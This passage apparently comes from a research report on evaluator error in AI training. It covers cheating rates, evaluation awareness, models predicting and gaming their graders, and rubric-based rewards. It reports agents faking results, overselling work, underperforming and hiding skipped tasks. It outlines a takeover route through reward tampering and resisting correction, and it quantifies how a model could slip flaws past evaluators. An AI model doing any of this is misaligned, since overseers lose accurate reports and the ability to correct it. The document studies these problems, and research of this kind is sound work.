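| Impossible tasks, cited by Redwood Research | Claude Mythos Preview, clearly told not to cheat | about 20% |
| Going beyond the permitted target, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| First round of team tasks, Vaid | Agents told that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Ordinary tasks, Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
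| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In Gray Swan's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and cheating rates among Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. A capable agent therefore doesn't have to cheat often. The companies with the lowest rates have probably learned to discourage at least the kinds of cheating that their staff can recognize.

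Testers can't count kinds of cheating that nobody recognizes, so a low rate is less reassuring about those. Greenblatt expects overselling to be harder to remove than blatant cheating, partly because it is often unclear whether the agent has misbehaved or made an innocent mistake. His agents usually admitted what they had done when he asked, but this may not hold elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

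One agent's cheating can also lead others on the same project to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The agents then moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An evaluator who catches the first cheat in a long team project therefore can't assume the rest of the work is sound.

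### Low effort without cheating

A model can also do poor work without cheating. Greenblatt found that agents often seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. He suspects the causes differ in part from those of their overselling.

Greenblatt had also heard second-hand that an earlier Anthropic model made up bad reasons why some safety research wasn't useful, apparently because it disliked the research. He could not clearly reproduce the behavior when he tried a single prompt on Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

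Low effort is hard to recognize on difficult work. If a model completes a third of what a task requires, the evaluator may be able to measure the shortfall but can't tell from the score whether the model couldn't do more or didn't try. Giving the model a similar task with a different stated purpose might reveal the difference, but few real assignments have a similar task to compare against. Measuring how often the model cheats would not reveal the problem either, since a model can hold back without tampering with anything.

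### Waiting for the results

The errors in a long project often show up eventually, so a developer might reward the results instead of grading the work. For some tasks, the results come quickly. An agent that tries to make a program faster can time it within seconds, and one that proposes a better way to train a small model may find out by the next day whether it works. If a customer has to ask for the same repair twice, the second request is a useful signal that comes within a week or so.

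Other results take much longer. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where reinforcement learning is harder to apply because success is slow to confirm. Developers also release new models while they wait. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a result that took six months would concern a model two releases out of date.

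The developer could still train the new model on the old model's decisions and their results. This may do little to correct the new model's own habits, because the new model might have made different decisions. Greenblatt also suggests that a capable model might recognize that it had not taken the recorded actions, and learn from them in a way that barely affects its own behavior.

Real results are also hard to use for comparing several attempts at the same task, because a company that asks for a market report will usually act on only one version. Luck affects the outcome too. Suppose good reports lead to a successful product 60 percent of the time and poor ones 50 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need results from nearly 400 products based on good reports and as many based on poor ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

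With enough data, luck would mostly average out. A more persistent error arises when the reward depends on whether anyone has discovered a problem by a certain date. Suppose an agent fails at an analysis half the time and fakes it when it fails. A quick check catches 60 percent of the fakes, another 20 percent come to light within a year, and the rest stay hidden longer. Waiting a year would halve the training advantage of faking, from 0.2 to 0.1. But if the agent can learn to produce only fakes that stay hidden for more than a year, its advantage is 0.5 whether or not the developer waits.

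The agent would find it harder to learn those fakes because it would receive far fewer scores, and each would arrive late. Waiting therefore offers protection, but less against a model that can predict which faults will surface. Greenblatt warns that training this way could produce tricks that survive more scrutiny for longer.

An agent might also influence the result directly. If its reward depends on a customer's satisfaction after a year, it could gain by discouraging the customer from investigating a fault. Greenblatt worries that training on real, long-running work could teach models to care about distant outcomes, such as whether anyone ever notices a cheat. In the extreme case, which he and his colleague Alex Mallen treat as a route to AI takeover, models would tamper with whatever later determines their reward and keep people from correcting it. No current evidence shows a model doing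 this on such a scale. By this argument, though, waiting longer to assign the reward can give a model a reason to interfere with events long after it has delivered the work.

Results that take a long time to arrive may be more useful for checking graders than for scoring each attempt. A developer could follow up a sample of old projects, find out which faults the graders had missed, and teach them to look for those faults. But the lessons would apply best to similar tasks. If time horizons kept growing tenfold each year, then by the end of a year-long follow-up, graders would be judging projects about ten times as long as the ones it covered.

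## How well AI systems predict their evaluators

A model can exploit only the errors it can predict, so the amount of exploitable error depends on what information it has about its evaluator. The agent that writes research reports, for example, might detect that a request is a graded exercise and not a customer's order. It might also predict the grade, predict that this grader will overlook a skipped analysis, or identify the grader as a particular AI model.

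A model may recognize that it is being tested without being able to predict which mistakes its evaluator will overlook. Predicting those oversights matters most for training, but researchers have mostly measured how well models recognize tests, which is easier.

### Recognizing a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and some look for it in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, simple formulas that try to separate two kinds of prompt using a model's internal activity as it reads them. The researchers fitted the probes on 203 prompts and tested them on 400 others, some typical of testing and some of ordinary use. They studied 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The probes worked better on larger models, and the improvement roughly followed a power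 law.

The evidence for the trend is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers left out the Qwen family, whose signal did not grow with model size. The families they kept include GPT-OSS, with only one model, and Llama, with two. They also based the trend on each model's best layer. Larger models usually have more layers, which would by itself raise the best result somewhat. One of the prompts used to fit the probes asks the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, so the probes may partly detect talk about testing.

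*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six newer open models, including two from the Qwen family. In every model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it would score a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The distinction between test and ordinary prompts therefore seems to be common across models, though its growth with model size is uncertain.

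The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether closed models can tell records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. Guessing would again be right 50 percent of the time. Anthropic published the results in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026).

| Model | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79% | 72% |
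| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not tested | 84% |

Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview. But the overall ranking of the four models doesn't match their order by release date or general capability, and a few models from one company can't establish a general trend.

Researchers can also count how often models mention testing in their written reasoning. OpenAI did this for o3, one of its earlier reasoning models, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026). The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during a stretch of reinforcement learning that was aimed at capabilities and included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

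These mentions are a poor guide to ability. Mythos 5 was the most accurate model in the institute's June comparison, yet it never mentioned that it might be in a test during the institute's main evaluation. Opus 4.8 had done so in 26.3 percent of runs in the previous round of testing. The institute attributes the change mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to leave such thoughts out. Mentions have not risen steadily either. Anthropic found fewer in Opus 4.8 than in the older Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but significantly more in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

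Other measures are also inconsistent with one another. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared probes, descriptions of internal activity, and the model's own rating of how likely a session was to be a test. All three distinguished tests from real sessions, but they correlated only weakly. Either evaluation awareness has several components or some of the measures are unreliable.

### Predicting the score

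Reward models show that a language model can learn to predict ratings from many examples. An agent in training is not taught to predict its grader this way, so it would have to infer the grader's preferences from the task and past rewards.

Some models try to predict what their evaluators will check. An early version of Opus 4.8 had to add a post to a shop's social media scheduler. Nothing in the task mentioned grading, but the model listed what "the grader probably checks", including the discount code, the web address and the absence of hashtags. Anthropic does not report whether these guesses were right, and found no clear cases of the finished model reasoning openly about a grader in this way.

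Some of this reasoning may never appear in writing. To look for it, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic sampled 50 points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5 percent of episodes, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.8 was reasoning about a grader that neither the task nor the model's own text had mentioned. A second check classified 0.5 percent of all episodes as attempts to game the grader, though some of those involved tasks that did mention grading. Both rates are rough because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions and can miss reasoning between the sampled points.

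The best evidence that such thoughts contain useful information comes from a version of Mythos 5. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with graders during coding tasks, the model's reward fell. If thinking about the grader raises the reward, the model's picture of the grader must be at least partly correct. Suppression changed the code little and mostly affected how the model presented its work. The model less often flagged small decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it was following instructions. It had apparently learned what kind of writing its graders rewarded. Anthropic does not consider all of these habits desirable.

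When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests, the same habits became less common, but thoughts about graders declined only modestly. Something besides those thoughts must therefore contribute to the habits.

Models also make wrong predictions about their evaluators. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. In one of OpenAI's test settings, o3 considered a wider range of theories about what would earn reward as training went on. This is evidence that o3 reasoned more about the grader, but it doesn't establish that its theories became more accurate.

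Human evaluators' judgments also depend on what they can see, which makes them harder to predict. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared people's ratings of errors with and without an accompanying picture. The picture made no significant difference overall, but it made people judge errors of color and type more severely. The ranking of errors also differed from that in an earlier study. Predicting a rating may require information about what material the rater had as well as what the rater cares about.

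### Predicting what the evaluator will miss

Direct tests of whether AI models can predict their evaluators' oversights seem to be rare. Studies of evaluators show that these oversights often follow patterns, which a model could learn. Fregnan and colleagues' reviewers found one bug less often when its file came last, and all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed the same seven omissions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers often skimmed or matched keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

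Evidence of how well AI systems predict their evaluators is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic reviewed 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and singled out one in which a version of Opus 4.8 faced two conflicting requirements. The model favored the one it expected the grader to mark, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. In OpenAI's tests, o3's reasoning included speculation about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code. Correct guesses of this kind would help a model exploit its evaluator, but nobody has reported how often the two models guessed correctly.

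A model can predict an evaluator's scores accurately even if it can't distinguish the errors the evaluator catches from the ones the evaluator misses. The best single reviewer in Litvak's study caught 71 of 100 planted errors, so a model that predicted "caught" every time would be right 71 percent of the time. A better test would be to give the model one error that the reviewer caught and one that the reviewer missed, and have it pick the missed one. Random guessing would then be right half the time.

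This measure also indicates how much the knowledge is worth. Suppose an evaluator misses a share *m* of flaws, and a model can choose between two flawed versions of its work. When the evaluator would miss exactly one of the flaws, the model picks that version with probability *a*. If the evaluator's verdicts on the two versions are independent, the chosen version passes with probability

*m*² + 2*m*(1 − *m*)*a*

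If *m* is 0.29, as it was for Litvak's best reviewer, a model that guesses gets a flawed version past the evaluator 29 percent of the time. If it picks correctly three times in four, the rate rises to 39 percent, and if it always picks correctly, to 50 percent. With ten versions to choose from, perfect prediction would raise the rate to 97 percent. A real agent can't choose its flaws this freely, but the calculation shows that an evaluator can become much easier to exploit even if its error rate doesn't change.

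### Identifying the evaluator

Predictable errors are usually specific to one evaluator, so it helps to know who or what is grading. For example, Opus 4.7 graded transcripts more leniently when told that another copy of Claude had written them, but Anthropic found no significant sign of this bias in Mythos 5. An agent that expected leniency from every Claude grader would therefore be wrong about Mythos 5.

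Models' guesses about who is testing them seem unreliable. According to OpenAI, METR found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognized an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI's researchers found that o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five alignment tests. The model seemed to use the name for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing, so the number of mentions would not show who it believed was testing it.

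A question's source is easier to recognize when the question has been published. In a test of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, Mythos 5 recognized a puzzle from a 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. It recalled the answer that the paper defends and inferred that this was "the expected answer", which helped it predict the grade. An original training task has no published source to recognize. None of this work measures how often models identify their evaluators correctly, so there is no trend to report.

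### Knowing the grader and acting on it

A model can know its grader's habits and still do the task as intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such knowledge by giving it to them directly. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

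A late checkpoint of o3, from before any safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time when they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

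The researchers also ran 14 coding tests in which the documents described preferences about programming style. The models' sensitivity to the grader tended to rise during training in these tests too, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little. This result makes it less likely that training simply made the models more responsive to anything they read.

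The documents supplied the beliefs about the grader, so these experiments measure how readily o3 acted on them. They don't show that o3 could have discovered a real grader's preferences. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gave the released model. The results still matter for the forecast because they suggest that the same knowledge can have a larger effect later in training.

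There is also evidence that AI systems can recognize that they are being evaluated without making much use of it. In one of OpenAI's settings, o3 wrote about oversight more and more often during training, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Anthropic found that most of Mythos 5's thoughts about graders only noted that a grader existed. Opus 4.8 was good at recognizing tests, but it was still more honest than its predecessors about faults in its own coding work. When Anthropic asked it to summarize flawed work, it left out important failures only 3.7 percent of the time.

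That last result is hard to interpret, since a model may behave well partly because it recognizes a test. In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing passages about being in a test from a model's reasoning made covert misbehavior more common, and inserting such passages made it less common. Neither edit accounted for all of the behavior. In a similar experiment, Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's internal signs of evaluation awareness, and misbehavior rose modestly. But suppressing some unrelated patterns had effects of comparable size, so awareness may explain only part of the increase.

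Measuring whether models act on their predictions about graders will probably become harder. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the conflict with the user as a trap and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that. The researchers used invented documents partly to avoid this problem. Reading the models' reasoning cannot fully replace testing their behavior, because in the researchers' tests two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

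### Are models learning faster than evaluators improve?

Evaluators are improving too, so the growth of a model's knowledge is only half of the comparison. The UK institute's work comes closest to showing both halves. Its methods for making tests more realistic nearly eliminated models' spontaneous remarks about testing, but only slightly reduced their ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The models kept their lead on this narrow question. This doesn't show that they can also predict evaluators' oversights, since a model could recognize every test and still not know what the grader will miss.

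One way to improve an evaluator is to give it information that the model lacks. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues gave AI graders correct solutions or notes on particular problems, so that the graders could judge work on questions too hard for them to answer themselves. This works best where someone has already established the answer, which often hasn't happened for hard-to-check tasks.

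Developers can also use each new model as a grader, so evaluators may improve at the same pace as the agents they grade. It is unclear how this affects exploitable error. An agent and a grader that are copies of the same model may share blind spots, but the agent can't deliberately exploit flaws it can't detect. It could still exploit limits it can detect, such as the grader's lack of access to the data files. An agent that is stronger than its grader may also detect and exploit flaws that the grader can't detect.

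To compare the two rates of progress fairly, researchers would need to test successive models on the same tasks against a fixed evaluator. For example, Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 68 to 60 percent between two system cards published twelve days apart, after the institute changed its methods and reran the test. The gap between Opus 4.7's May result and Mythos 5's June result is 16 points, but the gap between the two models in the June test was 24.

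A direct study of evaluators' oversights could start with a fixed collection of flawed work and a record of which flaws one evaluator missed. Each new model would try to tell the missed flaws from the caught ones, as in the test described above. Researchers would then repeat the test with newer evaluators' verdicts on the same work. The models must not have seen the verdicts in training, and the researchers would have to make sure the models were trying to do well. Anthropic warns that a malicious model could easily underperform when asked to judge whether a session is real, and such a model could also underperform on this test.

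Both results are needed because a model can get better at predicting its evaluator and still get fewer flawed versions past it. Suppose today's evaluator misses 30 percent of flaws and today's model picks the missed one 60 percent of the time. By the formula above, the model gets a flawed version through 34 percent of the time. Suppose the next model picks correctly 90 percent of the time. The rate then falls to 17 percent if the next evaluator misses 10 percent of flaws, but rises to 40 percent if it misses 25 percent.

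## Commercial reasons to train on tasks that are hard to evaluate

An evaluator's mistakes can change a model only through the tasks its developer trains it on, so the forecast depends on how much of that training uses tasks that are hard to check. AI companies rarely publish this proportion, but their incentives and spending give some idea of how it will change.

### Why valuable work is often hard to check

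A company that chooses a strategy may wait years for the results, and it never learns what would have happened under the strategy it rejected. A research director faces the same problem. A lawyer may write a contract clause that matters only if the parties later have a dispute, and a doctor who decides against a scan usually doesn't find out what it would have shown. The manager of a large project works mainly through other people's decisions, so even a clear success or failure reveals little about the manager.

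Expert work is expensive partly because it is hard to check. If clients could recognize good legal advice by reading it, they could ask several inexpensive advisers and keep the best answer. Most clients can't, so they pay for training and reputation. Many kinds of expensive work are easier to check. A trading strategy, for example, visibly makes or loses money. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of the fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, which include trading and chip design as well as law and alignment research.

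Tasks that a program can check become less valuable to a leading developer once models master them. When several companies' models can do a task, customers can choose the cheapest model. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. To charge high prices, a developer needs its model to do things that cheaper models can't.

Tasks that a model has mastered are also of little use for training, because its attempts rarely earn different scores. If a model passes a task 70 percent of the time, eight attempts will all earn the same score about 6 percent of the time. At a 98 percent pass rate, this happens 85 percent of the time. When all the scores match, the computing power used on those attempts is wasted. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell training tasks. One interviewee said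 a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

When a model masters a task, the developer could replace it with a harder one that a program can still check, so mastery alone doesn't force anyone to train on hard-to-check work. But the replacement may not teach the skills that customers want. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in fields with checkable answers. If that pattern holds, a developer that wants a model with good legal judgment may have to train it on legal judgment.

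### What developers are buying

Developers buy much of their training material from outside companies. An "environment" is a setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it has instructions and a grader, which may be a set of tests or an AI model with a list of criteria. In the table below, the prices of a task and of the Slack copy come from Barber and Denain's interviews, and their figure for an ordinary website comes from SemiAnalysis. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the rate that recruiters advertise for attorneys. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data companies, gives prices for records of real users' behavior.

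| What developers buy | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One training task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 |
| An hour of an attorney's time | $400 |
| One record of a user's behavior, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) |
| One complete record of a piece of work, in China | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) |

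Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is much less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task they train on. A badly made task can therefore waste more money on computing power than it cost to buy.

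Much of the money goes to experts. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help train and grade models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) relays another report from The Information that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or about $410 million in those six months, which would have paid for a million hours of work even if every contractor had earned $400 an hour. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies.

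Mercor's chief executive expects this demand to keep growing. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the need for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He was announcing a $750 million investment in Mercor at a $20 billion valuation, so he had a strong incentive to believe this. The reported revenue is stronger evidence than his forecast.

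However, spending on experts doesn't always pay for training on hard-to-check tasks, because an expert can write a problem with a definite answer and a program can then grade every attempt. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected strong growth in routine office tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record. One founder said developers concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable. Some of the spending therefore pays for turning office work into tasks with reliable checks, which reduces evaluator error. The published figures don't separate this spending from payment for expert judgment.

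### How a rubric becomes a score

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on legal advice and has it attempt each task 64 times, a number that one interviewee mentioned. If a lawyer spent half an hour grading each attempt at $400 an hour, grading one task would cost $12,800, about five times Mechanize's estimate for computing power. If the lawyer spent five hours writing a rubric (a list of criteria), the rubric would cost $2,000, and an AI model could use it to grade all 64 attempts. Researchers call this method "rubrics as rewards".

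It works in four steps:

1. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item.
2. The model in training makes several attempts at the task.
3. A grader model reads each attempt and marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A program adds up the points, and the total becomes the attempt's reward.

The research report from the earlier example might be graded with the rubric below. Suppose the agent cleans the data but can't get the analysis to work. In one attempt it admits this, and in another it makes up a result. The grader sees only the finished text.

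| Criterion | Points | Honest report | Faked report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests whether the published finding still holds | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains how the agent cleaned the data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States the report's limitations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Draws a conclusion that follows from the results | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 10 |

A fully informed judge would give the faked report 2 points, for the data cleaning, so the evaluator error on that report is 8 points. Training reinforces the faked report over the honest one.

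The rubric doesn't require the agent to supply code that reproduces its figures. An agent loses nothing by neglecting criteria the expert left out, and may gain by spending the effort on the listed ones instead. Experts are likely to omit criteria because they do much of their work by habit. For example, a lawyer may check that a cited case is still good law without thinking of this as a separate step.

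Work that only appears to meet the criteria is harder to fix by writing a longer list of them. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that agents sometimes mentioned missing work in a limitations section, but worded it so that a reader couldn't tell they had simply skipped part of the task. He also found agents very reluctant to test whether a whole program worked, even when he asked. They preferred narrow tests of small pieces, which were almost sure to pass. A grader could truthfully mark "states limitations" as met in the first case and "includes tests" as met in the second.

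The grader model also makes its own mistakes. BankerToolBench, a benchmark of investment-banking work, averages 150 criteria per task. A grader that marks each criterion correctly 95 percent of the time averages seven or eight mistakes per attempt. If all criteria are worth the same, random mistakes would typically shift the total score by about 2 percentage points in either direction. But if the grader always accepts the agent's claim to have met the same seven or eight criteria, the agent can get about 5 percent of the points without doing that work.

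Longer rubrics give the model more detailed feedback, but graders may apply them less consistently. Garg (2026) makes this point in *Rethinking Environments for Long Horizon Work* about work that models can't yet do well. His company, Theta Software, builds training environments, so he has an interest in presenting rubrics as hard to get right. Some developers might prefer to reward only work that meets every criterion, but then a single grading error can fail perfect work. With ten criteria and a grader that is right 95 percent of the time on each, perfect work would pass only about 60 percent of the time.

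Garg also recommends letting the grader inspect what the agent did. If the task is to repair a failed software release, for instance, the grader should read the system's logs to see whether the software is running, because a record that the agent requested a new release doesn't establish this. The grader should have read-only access.

Theta also runs what Garg calls "gold", "no-op" and "variance" tests on its rubrics. He doesn't describe them, but the names suggest they check that a known good answer scores well, doing nothing earns no points, and repeated grading gives the same result. The example rubric could pass all three and still give the faked report full marks. A rubric that requires a particular sequence of steps would stop some fakes, but Garg warns that it would also reject sound work done another way.

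AI models also increasingly help write the rubrics. Garg describes them as helping to create and check rubrics, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about contractors "just using LLMs" for work they should have done themselves. A developer paying for an expert's judgment may then partly get a model's. If similar models write the rubric, attempt the task and grade the attempt, an omission in the rubric is less likely to be noticed.

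### Training on real usage

Customers' requests are another source of training tasks. They reflect what people want more closely than tasks written by contractors do, and a developer with many users can collect them at little cost. Barber and Denain report that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use their customers' data to build tasks. Developers without such a product may try to buy the data. According to 硅星人, the founder of a profitable AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek about trends in the technology, and the friend advised selling data instead.

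The high prices of these records are evidence that developers want them, but not of how developers use them. Developers might train a model to imitate successful users or turn the records into tasks with ordinary graders, and neither use requires treating the customer's reaction as a score. Evaluator error depends much more on the customer when the developer rewards a model for work the customer accepts.

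Customers have an advantage over hired graders because they know what they wanted and eventually use the work. But many customers ask for work they can't judge themselves. Someone who wants a medical explanation or a contract analysis may accept an answer because it sounds confident.

Greenblatt thinks companies are fairly likely to use reinforcement learning on real usage, partly because it could fix the overselling and low effort that make agents less useful. He also points out that this would make inoculation prompting harder to use. In that method, developers tell a model during training that exploiting a flawed score is acceptable in that exercise, so that it is less likely to learn to cheat elsewhere. They can't add this instruction to a job the model has already done for a customer, and often can't repeat the job with it. They would have to pair the old record with an instruction the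 model never saw, which Greenblatt expects to work less well.

### Pressure for better evaluation

Companies lose money when customers discover that an agent's work is bad, so they have a strong reason to fix the faults customers notice, but less reason to fix the others. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None* that people who buy AI for programming can measure what they get, while buyers in the much larger market for other office work mostly can't. If he is right, companies have the least commercial reason to fix faults on the tasks where evaluator error is largest.

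Careful buyers can still learn a lot about how well models work. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 percent on the rubrics (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a later test of six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two named in the title, met the employee standard. These tests took Epoch's staff more work than most benchmarks require, and many customers won't put in that effort.

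Developers also want reliable scores because bad ones waste training. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". Chinese developers now measure how much a purchased dataset improves a model and blacklist suppliers of poor data, according to 硅星人. The same article reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59 percent. These are programming problems with automatic tests, so grading mistakes are relatively easy to demonstrate. A developer would find it harder to prove that a supplier's rubrics for business strategy are bad.

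Agents that oversell their work also slow down AI companies' own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing to mean that the company's business depends on AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company in that position uses its own agents for research, so it suffers all the harm from a misleading result. It also employs people who are unusually good at recognizing one.

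### Which fixes would reach the hardest tasks

Greenblatt gives about a 45 percent chance that the misbehavior he saw will be almost completely gone within a year on comparable tasks. He expects companies to fix the faults that are easy to notice and measure, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will lead them to fix the rest. He describes four ways companies might make their agents good enough for research that improves AI capabilities.

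A company might collect better data and labels for the parts of AI research that are reasonably easy to verify. Its agents could then become reliable at tasks such as making training faster, while remaining unreliable at safety research that looks nothing like those tasks.

A company might also organize its research around measurements that are easy to check and train agents to be extremely good at improving the measured results. If this worked, the company could make rapid progress without learning to evaluate harder work. Greenblatt expects that this approach would not help with safety research that is hard to check.

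The company could instead develop methods that help people supervise AI on tasks where human experts mostly agree. Some safety research consists of such tasks and would benefit. But Greenblatt thinks these methods would fall far short of what is needed to hand safety research over to AI, because much of that research is conceptually confusing and experts disagree about it.

The remaining option is to rely on general methods that carry good behavior over from checkable tasks to all others. Greenblatt believes this would probably solve most or all of the problem if the models aren't secretly working against their developers, but he expects it to achieve little by default if they are.

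All but the last of these routes could satisfy investors and most customers with little improvement on the hardest tasks. Greenblatt isn't certain companies will do even that much, since they may misjudge their commercial interests. He thinks someone will eventually have to build difficult tests of very hard-to-check work and train AI to do well on them, but that companies have no strong commercial reason to do this.

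### Is training on open-ended work succeeding?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their ongoing CRUX tests give agents long, messy assignments. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents had written. Naam reports a similar contrast at OpenAI, where time horizons on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

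This gap could exist because developers do little training on open-ended work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* offers some indirect support. It finds that 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations have at least one task with five or more AI benchmark questions, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. However, Mercor sells evaluations and profits from showing where they are missing, many healthcare tasks are physical, and developers don't necessarily train on what benchmarks measure. If open-ended work is still a small part of training, evaluator errors on that work have had little chance to shape models, and their influence will grow as developers train on more of it.

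Alternatively, developers may already do a lot of this training and get poor results because the scores are inaccurate. Exploitable error would then already be a problem, and it would be contributing to the weak performance. The gap between the two kinds of task is consistent with both explanations. METR found progress on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap doesn't mean that open-ended work has stopped improving.

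Greenblatt gives weak evidence that developers do at least some training on hard-to-evaluate tasks and that it partly works. The people who told him that Codex oversold its work less than Claude also said Codex was less competent on loosely specified or hard-to-check tasks. He suspects that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on relatively more tasks that are difficult to grade, which made them better at such tasks overall but also more prone to misleading behavior. This is a guess based partly on hearsay about two companies' older models. If it is right, a developer can train on flawed scores, teach its model to oversell, and still end up with a more useful product. Customers would then reward the developer for continuing by buying that product.

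## When growing error favors models that pursue the evaluator's approval

Developers who train models on open-ended work will sometimes reward bad work, and the effect on the model depends on why it did that work. Suppose the agent writing the research report gets full marks for a faked analysis. It may have faked it to get a high score, out of a habit of filling in every section, or because it thought the customer wanted a placeholder. Reinforcement strengthens whichever of these produced the fake, and each would lead to different behavior on the next task.

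### How training selects among motivations

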